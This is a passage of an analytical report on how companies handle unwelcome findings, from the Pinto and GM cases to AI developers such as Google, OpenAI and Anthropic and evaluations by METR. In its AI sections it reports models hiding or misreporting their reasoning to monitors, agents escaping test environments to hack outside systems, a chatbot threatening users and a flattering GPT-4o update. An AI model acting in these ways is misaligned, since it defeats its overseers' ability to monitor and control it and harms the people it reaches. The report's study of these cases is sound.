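Lawyers for an injured person search a company's files for the few pages most likely to persuade a jury, and journalists then quote those pages. This can make an ordinary company look wicked. Valukas's team collected 41 million documents at General Motors. If only one in a million had contained a callous remark, journalists would have had 41 documents to quote, enough for a long and damning article.

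A damaging memo is still good evidence if it records the decision in dispute, even if someone had to search hard to find it. The Pinto memo is poor evidence because it concerns a different decision. Selection can also make companies look better than they are, since the firms that conceal most carefully may leave nothing for a lawyer to find, and settlements can keep papers out of public view. Quoted documents are therefore a bad guide to how often companies conceal harms, and could make concealment seem either more or less common than it is.

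Histories of invention have a similar bias. In the *Invention* chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton writes that historians have covered only some of the inventions that later succeeded. Because Conner made a fortune from a small disk drive, readers hear about the one that Seagate set aside. They seldom hear about inventions that companies dropped and nobody missed. If incumbents drop a hundred inventions and ten later succeed elsewhere, a reader who knows only those ten will think the incumbents were always wrong, and may suspect that they suppressed the inventions deliberately.

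Edgerton gives the example of a new kind of electric lamp, invented by the German chemist Walter Nernst, that worried General Electric around 1900. A German company, AEG, bought the rights, but the lamp had only modest success, mostly in small specialised markets such as early fax machines. If General Electric had bought the rights and never sold the lamp, books might now describe it as an important invention that a monopoly suppressed.

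### The Pogue carburettor

Popular accounts use the word "suppression" for very different cases. Saunders and Levine say they do not want to draw bright lines around the term, and their examples include Liggett's XA cigarette, which seems to have involved both shelving and concealment. Popular accounts go further and apply the word to an invention that never worked, the carburettor of the Canadian inventor Charles Nelson Pogue. According to the legend, Pogue found a way to drive 200 miles on a gallon of petrol, but after oil men visited him, nobody saw him or his carburettor again.

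A car of the 1930s might have gone 20 miles on a gallon, with an engine that turned perhaps a fifth of the petrol's energy into motion. To go ten times as far on a gallon, the same car driven the same way would have needed twice as much energy as the petrol contained. A carburettor only mixes fuel with air, so it cannot supply the extra energy. Pogue did hold patents, but his carburettor could not have achieved this mileage, so there was no working invention for a company to shelve.

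FEE's *Is the Rise of Illiberalism Driven by Fear of Innovation and Competition?* (2020), from an American free-market foundation, calls the legend bogus but praises it for making a true point about powerful interests. It then briefly covers lobbying against margarine, Thomas Edison's propaganda against alternating current, a recording device that Bell Labs did not sell, and products designed to wear out. Edison was trying to frighten people away from a competitor's product, while Bell Labs left its own product unused. These cases share only a company's fear of competition or lost sales.

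The word "suppression" is broad, which may help to explain why such different cases end up in one list. It explains much less about the Pinto, whose story spread as one of murder for profit and didn't depend on the term. Hindsight and the habit of reading intention into harm probably explain more of that case.

### Is one broad word good enough?

Using one word anyway can be reasonable, because the harm is the same whatever the company's motive. Someone burned in a Pinto is no better off if Ford's departments were merely confused, and buyers lose a useful product whether its owner feared it or forgot about it.

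Proof of intent is also rare, and companies can make it rarer. Gioia recalls that Ford's legal office banned the public use of the word "problem", even in service bulletins, because it suggested an admission of fault, and employees had to write "condition" instead. A historian who finds no mention of a problem in such papers cannot tell whether anyone saw one. If critics may allege suppression only when they can prove a motive, the companies with the most careful lawyers will escape the charge.

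Companies also benefit when people blame a scandal on confusion. General Motors quickly announced that its investigator had found no cover-up. When a columnist at the trade publication WardsAuto mentioned exploding Pintos, a Ford manager who did not want to be named contacted the columnist, called them a myth and cited Schwartz's article. The columnist then retracted the claim, so the article was useful to Ford, though it may also be sound.

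These are good reasons to hold companies responsible without proof of intent, and some remedies do. NHTSA proposed a stricter standard for fuel tanks in 1968 and adopted it in 1976, after long opposition from the industry. Ford then improved the tank for the 1977 Pinto, and nobody had to establish why it had waited. Using a broad word does little harm when the remedy is a product standard or compensation for the injured.

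Treating the three as one thing does more damage when the remedy depends on what went wrong inside the company. If the scandal was that Ford put a price on lives, the obvious answer is to punish companies for doing so. According to Overlawyered, injured people sought and won punitive damages from Ford because of a cost-benefit analysis. But every carmaker has to trade some safety against cost, since more money could always make a car a little safer. A company that fears punishment for the calculation may stop writing it down, or stop making it. It will then weigh safety less carefully and leave less evidence for the next investigator.

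Dowie wondered how long Ford would go on selling lethal cars if its leaders were serving twenty-year prison terms. That threat might have made them more careful about the design, but it would not have gotten the crash tests to the recall office before its first vote. Gioia doubts that a code of ethics would have helped either, because he and his colleagues did not notice they were facing an ethical question. He recommends training in which a familiar case takes an unexpected turn, so that employees learn when to stop and think. Such training would have been useless at the cigarette companies, where executives already understood the harm, and a company that is hiding something would gladly accept it instead of prosecution.

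If an invention was not really shelved, a remedy for shelving achieves nothing. One such remedy, which Saunders and Levine consider, is to make patent owners license inventions they do not use. Pogue's carburettor patents expired decades ago, so anyone may build his design without a licence, yet nobody sells a car that gets 200 miles to the gallon with it.

A writer with no evidence of motive can still say that a company had the result and did not act on it. That is already a serious charge, and it will remain true if meeting minutes later reveal the motive.

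## What AI developers have done with unwelcome results

AI developers, the companies that build systems such as ChatGPT, get unwelcome results of both kinds. A new AI system may be an invention that would take sales from an older product. A safety result, meaning a finding about an AI system's dangers, failures or harmful effects, may put off customers or bring in regulators. Courts have examined few of these cases, so outsiders know less about them than about the cigarette and ignition-switch cases. They rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish, what outside evaluators were allowed to publish and what employees told reporters.

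### Google's unreleased chatbots

In January 2020 Google researchers published a paper on Meena, a program that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Google demonstrated its successor, LaMDA, at a conference in May 2021. Both were large language models, which learn to continue text by processing enormous amounts of writing. Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA in 2022 but never put either program on general release. OpenAI, then a much smaller company, launched ChatGPT that November and quickly won millions of users.

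Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to do more with LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had turned them down, at least once because the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

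Critics suspect that Google was also protecting its search revenue. Advertisements next to search results brought in more than half the income of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. A chatbot also cost more to run. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a chatbot probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

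Under the definitions used here, Google's conduct was neglect, even though its executives made a decision, because they left everyone else free to build a chatbot. Google did not conceal its research. It published papers on its chatbots, and in 2017 its researchers had published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. Nor was this shelving, because Google did not use its patent on the transformer to stop OpenAI.

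Google's motive for delaying its chatbot is harder to establish. It announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The technology can't have become much safer in that time, so safety standards alone do not explain the delay. Fear of losing search revenue could explain the sudden change, since there is little point in protecting sales that a competitor is about to take anyway. But fear for Google's reputation could explain it equally well, because ChatGPT had shown that people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes. They were less forgiving of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of its market value in one day after an advertisement showed Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong.

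The two fears also overlap, because the reputation Google wanted to protect was largely that of its search engine. Embarrassment probably worried the executives more than lost advertising did (perhaps a 70% chance). Christensen's account also fits fairly well, because Google seems to have judged its chatbots by the standards of its existing product. ChatGPT was worse than a search engine for checking a fact, but people used it to draft letters and write code, which they had never expected of a search engine. People had already disputed Google's motives in 2020, when it parted with the researcher Timnit Gebru over a paper on the risks of language models.

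### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. Within days, users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations, the fuller one on 2 May.

In that account, OpenAI said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and user trial, despite the testers' concerns, and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

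Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, worried but without enough data to persuade anyone. OpenAI's failure looks like neglect for the same reason. In November 2025, however, the New York Times reported that the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too flattering and had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem before the update launched. OpenAI had written in May that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper's account is right, managers had a clearer warning than OpenAI admitted and chose to discount it. But neither account suggests they believed the update would hurt people, so neglect is still the best classification, with a probability of about 85%.

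OpenAI could not have hidden the flattery, because anyone with an account could see it. But it could have blamed a technical fault and not mentioned the testers. It did mention them, which is decent evidence against concealment, even if it played down what they had said.

### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people close to the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. At least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, since it was putting the technology into the world.

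OpenAI disputed the report, saying that it had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024 and that the work was rigorous.

Anonymous sources are often right, and the reporter knows who they are. But readers cannot tell whether four people saw four different decisions or heard about the same one. On a small team they may all be describing a single argument with a single manager, in which case their four accounts are worth little more than one. Cunningham's message is better evidence because his name is on it. Kwon's is ambiguous because it could have come from a manager who wanted to bury bad news or from one who thought economists should suggest remedies.

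Nobody has identified a particular finding that OpenAI withheld, whereas the dispute over Meta's Project Mercury is about a known study. The complaint against OpenAI could therefore mean that it concealed a finished study of job losses, chose deliberate ignorance by turning such studies down, or only asked for a more hopeful tone. In 2023 its researchers co-wrote a paper estimating that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, so OpenAI was once willing to publish this kind of work.

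The sources are probably right (perhaps a 65% chance) that publishing unfavourable results became harder. There is roughly a 20% chance that someone in authority believed a specific finding of harm and withheld it. A list of the studies the team proposed, with the dates on which managers approved or stopped them, would be far more useful than a fifth anonymous source. Economists outside OpenAI can study jobs without its help, but they cannot see what people ask ChatGPT to do at work.

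### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate programs called classifiers to check conversations and block help with making biological weapons. On 14 August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers had failed to check a group of contractors for eleven months. The contractors held conversations with the models and judged the answers to give Anthropic feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unchecked access between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges.

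The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted reviewers. The outside firms that supplied the contractors had vetted them, but many could not have screened out someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon.

Anthropic then had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring as long as the model marked the dangerous conversations.

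The gap is a good example of failing to recognise a harm, or at least the risk of one. The setting was in Anthropic's own software, but apparently nobody had understood its effect. In February 2026, with the gap still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from its models as very low. Anthropic now says the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed the rating to low. The original rating was wrong, but there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew it at the time.

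Anthropic announced the gap about four months after closing it. General Motors took twenty months to report its ignition switch defect, and its drivers were in danger throughout. Anthropic's delay may still have held up other developers. It said it disclosed such failures partly so that they would look for the same fault, and they could have started looking in the spring.

The report is 186 pages long, and few people would have learned of the gap by skimming it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, calls the change to the earlier rating "quiet", and The Next Web points out that most news coverage led with something else. Exxon's climate papers were also public and little read, but Exxon's executives later contradicted them, which Anthropic did not do with its report.

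Anthropic did omit the details of one incident. It had given a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft. The review called the section it examined candid and largely faithful, but objected to the removal of every detail of the incident, which it considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. It argued that Anthropic could have published a less specific version. Anthropic printed this criticism and called it fair, but still left the details out. A model that Anthropic trained is hardly an independent reviewer. However, a company determined to hide the incident would not have told readers that it existed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the omission was concealment without knowing what happened.

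In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote that reading the document improved his opinion of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". He also mentions another oversight, in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs of a test and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic wrote that the classifier gap made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it did not know about.

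### Had AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

The August report also covered a danger Anthropic had been watching for, which is that AI systems could do much of the work of building better AI systems and speed up progress faster than anyone can manage. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, which it describes as a possible early warning.

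Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version it showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was less definite. That version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the same document that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

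The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far less than anyone can measure in something as vague as the pace of research. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess but left out its doubt, so someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have thought the threshold was some way off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

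The same day, METR published its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Much of the public evidence for this estimate comes from an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4.

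Not all of this counts towards the threshold, which concerns only the speed-up that AI causes. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace if only AI's share of the speed-up counts |
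|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 |

On these figures, Anthropic would cross the threshold at an overall pace of 2.25, which is well inside the confidence interval. AI may also have helped somewhat in the earlier period, which would lower the crossing point. An honest person could have written either "not yet" or "perhaps already", but writing the first for the public and the second for an evaluator is harder to justify.

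Anthropic had a reason to prefer saying that its models had not yet reached the threshold. Its policy listed measures it planned to complete by then, including security projects and the logging of all critical AI development, and Mowshowitz thought it was not close to completing all of them. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have liked to hear that its research had doubled in speed. The sentence was misleading, but somebody may simply have shortened the text. There is probably no more than a 20% chance that Anthropic's managers believed the threshold had been crossed and the company meant the sentence to hide it.

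Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, went further than the review. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), she wrote after reading her colleagues' report on the pace of research and Anthropic's safety policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On METR's central figures, AI alone would fall slightly short of doubling the pace, so she may be right, but the published evidence is inconclusive.

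### What the evaluators could print

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's findings. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

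This reason is believable. METR had seen data that competitors would value, on how Anthropic trains its models and how much computing power each stage uses. A company that sincerely feared rapid progress would also want to keep such data from competitors. Anthropic had already said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks earlier, that it could not share everything, because some information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. It offered evaluators deep access instead.

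Any company could hide almost anything by saying it needed to protect its methods, and readers cannot check that reason without seeing what is missing. Knowing whether the missing evidence is mostly alarming would help, because if Anthropic wanted only to protect its methods, it should have removed comforting evidence just as readily. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one, and he supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Members of Congress could then read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

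The redactions do not amount to concealment as defined here, because METR published the finding itself. They do make it hard for anyone else to judge whether the true figure is nearer 1.3 or 3. But METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which removes much of the advantage a company gains from silence in Ronald Dye's model.

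Six months earlier, companies had more ways to keep METR's findings from the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR wanted to know whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could run themselves without human knowledge or permission (a "rogue deployment"). It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to shut down.

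The four companies could not veto the report, but they could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. METR also said that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

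The right to leave silently could distort the result more than the redactions. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had dropped out, readers would have seen a report on four companies and had no reason to think there had been more. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers would not see any evidence if it had.

METR has nevertheless published criticism that must have been unwelcome to the companies, including in the May report. That same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic invited the same evaluators back and gave them more access, which it probably would not have done if its main aim had been to avoid embarrassment.

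### What employees tell reporters

Employees can get around a company's redactions by talking to journalists. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that more than two dozen people had described internal debates at the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the models had also hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given a misleading account of it. Some employees thought the companies should stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

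OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Two dozen sources are much harder to dismiss than four, but they are still a small part of two large workforces, and frightened employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. Some of what they said was already public. Anthropic had disclosed in August that it had a model, called Model 2, that it would use only internally. In September, one of its senior safety researchers had written publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. So the companies were not hiding the general worry. A regulator would need the individual tests, but the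 article gives little detail about them.

The companies that keep powerful models off the market use these models themselves and are not trying to protect an older product, so this differs from shelving, though it might look similar. If the employees are right about the danger, releasing the models would be worse than withholding them.

The leaks show that it is hard for a company to keep a widely shared worry secret. Suppose each employee who knows a secret has a 2% chance of telling a reporter in a given year, whatever the others do. If 200 people know it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^200, or about 2%. If only five know it, the chance is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Real employees influence one another, and a strict confidentiality agreement may silence all of them at once, so the exact figures mean little. But a general fear about new models will probably leak, while a single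 alarming test that only a manager and four researchers have seen probably won't. The cigarette makers' files suggest that secrets known to only a few people may be the more damaging ones.

### The cases that nobody can count

None of these cases is a clear example of concealment by an AI developer. They don't show that concealment is rare, though, because the public record includes the bad news that companies publish but not the results they successfully conceal.

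Suppose two developers each get ten unwelcome safety results. The first publishes eight and hides two. The second hides all ten, but an employee leaks one. Outsiders see nine results, eight of them published voluntarily, and may conclude that the industry discloses 89% of its unwelcome results. It actually discloses eight of twenty, or 40%. Outsiders may also think worse of the first developer than of the second, because they have seen eight unwelcome results from the first and only one from the second.

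Anthropic appears often here partly because it has published a lot about its own failures. The Next Web found that no competitor had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Competitors may have had better safeguards, found similar faults and not disclosed them, or never looked for faults. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk said that his AI company, xAI, had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. A company without a safety department may have few safety results to hide, but that would not make its models safer.

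## Which explanation best fits a dominant AI developer

The known cases are too skewed a sample to show how often AI developers hide things, but we can also approach the question through developers' incentives. How much a developer stands to gain or lose by acting on bad news about its own system depends on the kind of news.

### Four kinds of safety result

Imagine a company with the most popular chatbot in the world. In one year its staff report four things:

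- An odd string of characters makes the chatbot reveal other users' addresses. An engineer can repair this in two days.
- The chatbot remembers people's troubles and asks after them. This keeps subscribers, but a psychologist on the staff finds that it makes lonely people lonelier.
- A new model, which only employees use, has learned to hide its actions from the software that monitors it. The researchers who tested it blame the training method and think the company should stop using it.
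- Another team has built a better monitor. It catches most hidden actions but makes every answer take a third longer.

The company will almost certainly repair the address leak, for the same reason that the heater company would fit a cheap seal, but it gains much less from explaining the fault afterwards. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though other developers could have used one. Users had already seen the threats, so this was hardly concealment. With flaws like these, the greater danger is that nobody at the company notices them.

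The loneliness finding puts the company in roughly the same position as Meta with Project Mercury. Dropping the feature would lose subscribers, so managers have a motive to hide the finding. An easier option is not to fund the long study that would confirm it. The finding about hidden actions is worse for the company, because acting on it means giving up the model and perhaps the method behind every later model.

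Only the monitor is an invention, so it is the only one of the four that the company could shelve, and even then shelving is not a good explanation. The heater company locked up its wall panel because a competitor selling it would have taken its customers. A rival that used the monitor would have a slower chatbot, which would not draw customers away from the company. Suppose the company earns 100 a year, and using the monitor would cost it 10 in extra computing and another 15 from customers who leave for a faster rival. If every developer used the monitor, those customers would have no reason to leave, and the company would lose only 10. If only its rivals used it, the company would gain customers. The company therefore has good reason to leave the monitor unused but let everyone else have it, whereas shelving it would mean keeping it from them.

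A company that fears regulation might think differently, because a regulator that learns a working monitor exists can require companies to use one. American carmakers faced the same prospect with the pollution controls that an antitrust suit accused them of delaying. An AI developer that kept its monitor secret or refused to license it for this reason would be shelving it.

The innovator's dilemma fits the monitor only by analogy. Seagate passed over a drive that other buyers wanted, and it lost sales when a newcomer sold them one. The people the monitor protects may not be anyone's customers, so a developer could ignore it for years without losing a sale. But in both cases paying customers influence what the company funds, and few of an AI developer's customers ask for research on models that hide things.

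*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one of them (39%) were about better ways of training models on human feedback, which began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. None was about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

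Delaney and colleagues also asked how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected three areas to stay neglected: demonstrations of deceptive models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. The forecast about deceptive models was too pessimistic, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since published a good deal on the subject. Perhaps deception became a practical problem once the companies were selling agents that work unsupervised. The count also left out unpublished work, which companies may hold back because it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wants to write it up.

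### The case for concealment, premise by premise

The argument that a developer would conceal the loneliness finding or the hidden actions assumes that the company has no remedy that would preserve its profits, that it controls the evidence, and that outsiders are unlikely to find out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make much the same argument about technology companies in general.

Suppose acting on the finding would cost the company $1 billion. If it stays silent and outsiders find out, lawsuits and lost customers will cost it $4 billion. Staying silent then costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 25%.

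Outsiders can learn about a problem in a released model in at least three ways. Anyone with an account can test the model, employees can talk, and competitors can publish the same finding about their own models. If those routes have a 40%, 20% and 15% chance of exposing the problem, and they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 41%. The chance of exposure is then 59% and the expected loss from silence is about $2.4 billion, so the company should act. These figures are illustrative.

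Outside testing checks some findings much better than others. A researcher can find out in an afternoon that a chatbot leaks addresses, but learning how it affects lonely people over three years takes a long experiment or the company's records. For the loneliness finding, 40% is probably too high.

Employees in this industry change jobs often and sometimes speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has published summaries of 22 cases, 16 of them anonymous, without asking the companies for their side. One summary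 describes a tool that OpenAI built to work out which employees had seen leaked information. Such a tool would make the next employee more hesitant to speak out.

A competitor's disclosure can also lead a developer to discover a problem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered other people's computers. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

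### Models that only the company can test

The calculation is different for a model that the company never releases. In December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model was well above Anthropic's best released model in overall ability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. The public could not have measured this itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that AI companies rarely share such data.

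Published risk reports help outsiders only a little. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring.

If outsiders cannot test the model, fewer employees know about the finding and competitors have nothing quite like it, the chances of exposure by each group might be zero, 10% and 5%. The overall chance of exposure is then 1 − (0.9 × 0.95), or 14.5%. The expected loss from silence falls to $580 million, below the $1 billion cost of acting. The company would therefore hide a danger in an internal model that it would disclose in a released one.

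However, a dangerous internal model may leave evidence on somebody else's computers. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and OpenAI could not control what Hugging Face found in its own records. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would report incidents, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would considerably raise the chance of exposure, but the arrangement is voluntary and Anthropic could end it.

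The first premise is also weaker than it looks. A company that learns its model hides things can often keep it contained for longer, add monitoring or retrain it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests after the escapes while they added safeguards, and both companies survived. A company would have no profitable remedy only if it found that it had to abandon the whole training method. Researchers would struggle to prove such a broad claim, so managers could easily doubt it, and if they did, their silence would not be concealment.

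After the July incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This also counts somewhat against concealment, because it would be an odd request from a company mainly concerned with hiding dangers. But the incident was already public, and a law that binds every developer burdens each of them less than acting alone would, as with the monitor.

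### Missing the warning

People in a hurry can neglect a danger without any motive for hiding it. Coxon said that OpenAI and Anthropic cared more about beating each other than about safety. AIWI says that OpenAI cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days. Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

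Four advocacy groups are suing five developers over these and similar incidents. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July escape until days after it happened. If that is right, OpenAI was not concealing the escape during those days, because nobody there knew about it.

Test scores can also give managers false comfort. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *More compute, more capability* that most tests of AI agents limit the agent's computing power and then reduce its ability to one number. When the institute raised the limit, the measured ability changed. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model breaks into a network on one attempt in ten, a single-attempt test will put its success rate at 10%, but an attacker who can make twenty independent attempts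 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting in at least once.

Some tests have become too easy to tell the newest models apart. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results that AI systems passed about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered fifteen months later. METR found that one Claude model was at the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. If last year's model scored 98% and this year's scores 99%, a manager may conclude that little has changed, even if the new model is far more capable.

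Neglect is harder to believe at a company that employs teams to look for danger. No one at General Motors had all the evidence about its ignition switch, whereas the researchers who test an AI model can put their conclusions in a single report. But managers do not always believe explicit warnings, as happened the night before the Challenger launch. A manager who has heard several false alarms will find the next warning easier to dismiss.

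### Not asking, or not writing it down

Casper and colleagues argue that developers benefit from leaving dangers undocumented unless the law requires them to document them. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may implicate the company in a later lawsuit. If employees follow that advice, a manager can avoid learning of a danger, and an investigator will find no evidence that anyone suspected it.

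Deliberate ignorance explains the loneliness finding much better than it explains the hidden actions. The company can sell its chatbot without knowing how lonely its users are after three years. It has more need to know whether a model deceives its monitors, because that model may also be writing the company's software. Developers also have reason to run many of the tests for dangerous abilities because they want to know how capable their models are.

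### Secrets with a respectable reason

A company may also hold back part of a finding without meaning to hide a harm. Publishing exactly how a model evaded its monitor could let attackers copy the method, and publishing details of the model's training would help competitors. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions to METR's work.

AI companies have usually treated the amount of computing power used to train each model as a trade secret. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the subject had become more important than keeping the secret.

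The figure mattered because California's AI safety law uses 10^26 operations to decide which models count as the most advanced. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 since June, and McCandlish expected that to cover more of its own models, so the secrecy does not look like an attempt to escape regulation. But a trade secret can leave the public just as badly informed when the reason for keeping it is sincere. People outside the company had been overestimating the figure and may have thought the law covered more models than it did.

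### A secure lead or a close race

A developer that is far ahead can more easily control the evidence. Its competitors have no model strong enough to show the same problem, so they cannot publish anything about it. Its researchers have fewer comparable places to work, and an evaluator who offends it may lose access to the one model most worth testing.

But a developer with a lead also loses less by acting. A three-month pause would leave a developer that is twelve months ahead with a nine-month lead, but would put one that is only a month ahead two months behind. The premise that no remedy would preserve profits is therefore most plausible in a close race, while the other two premises are most plausible when the lead is secure.

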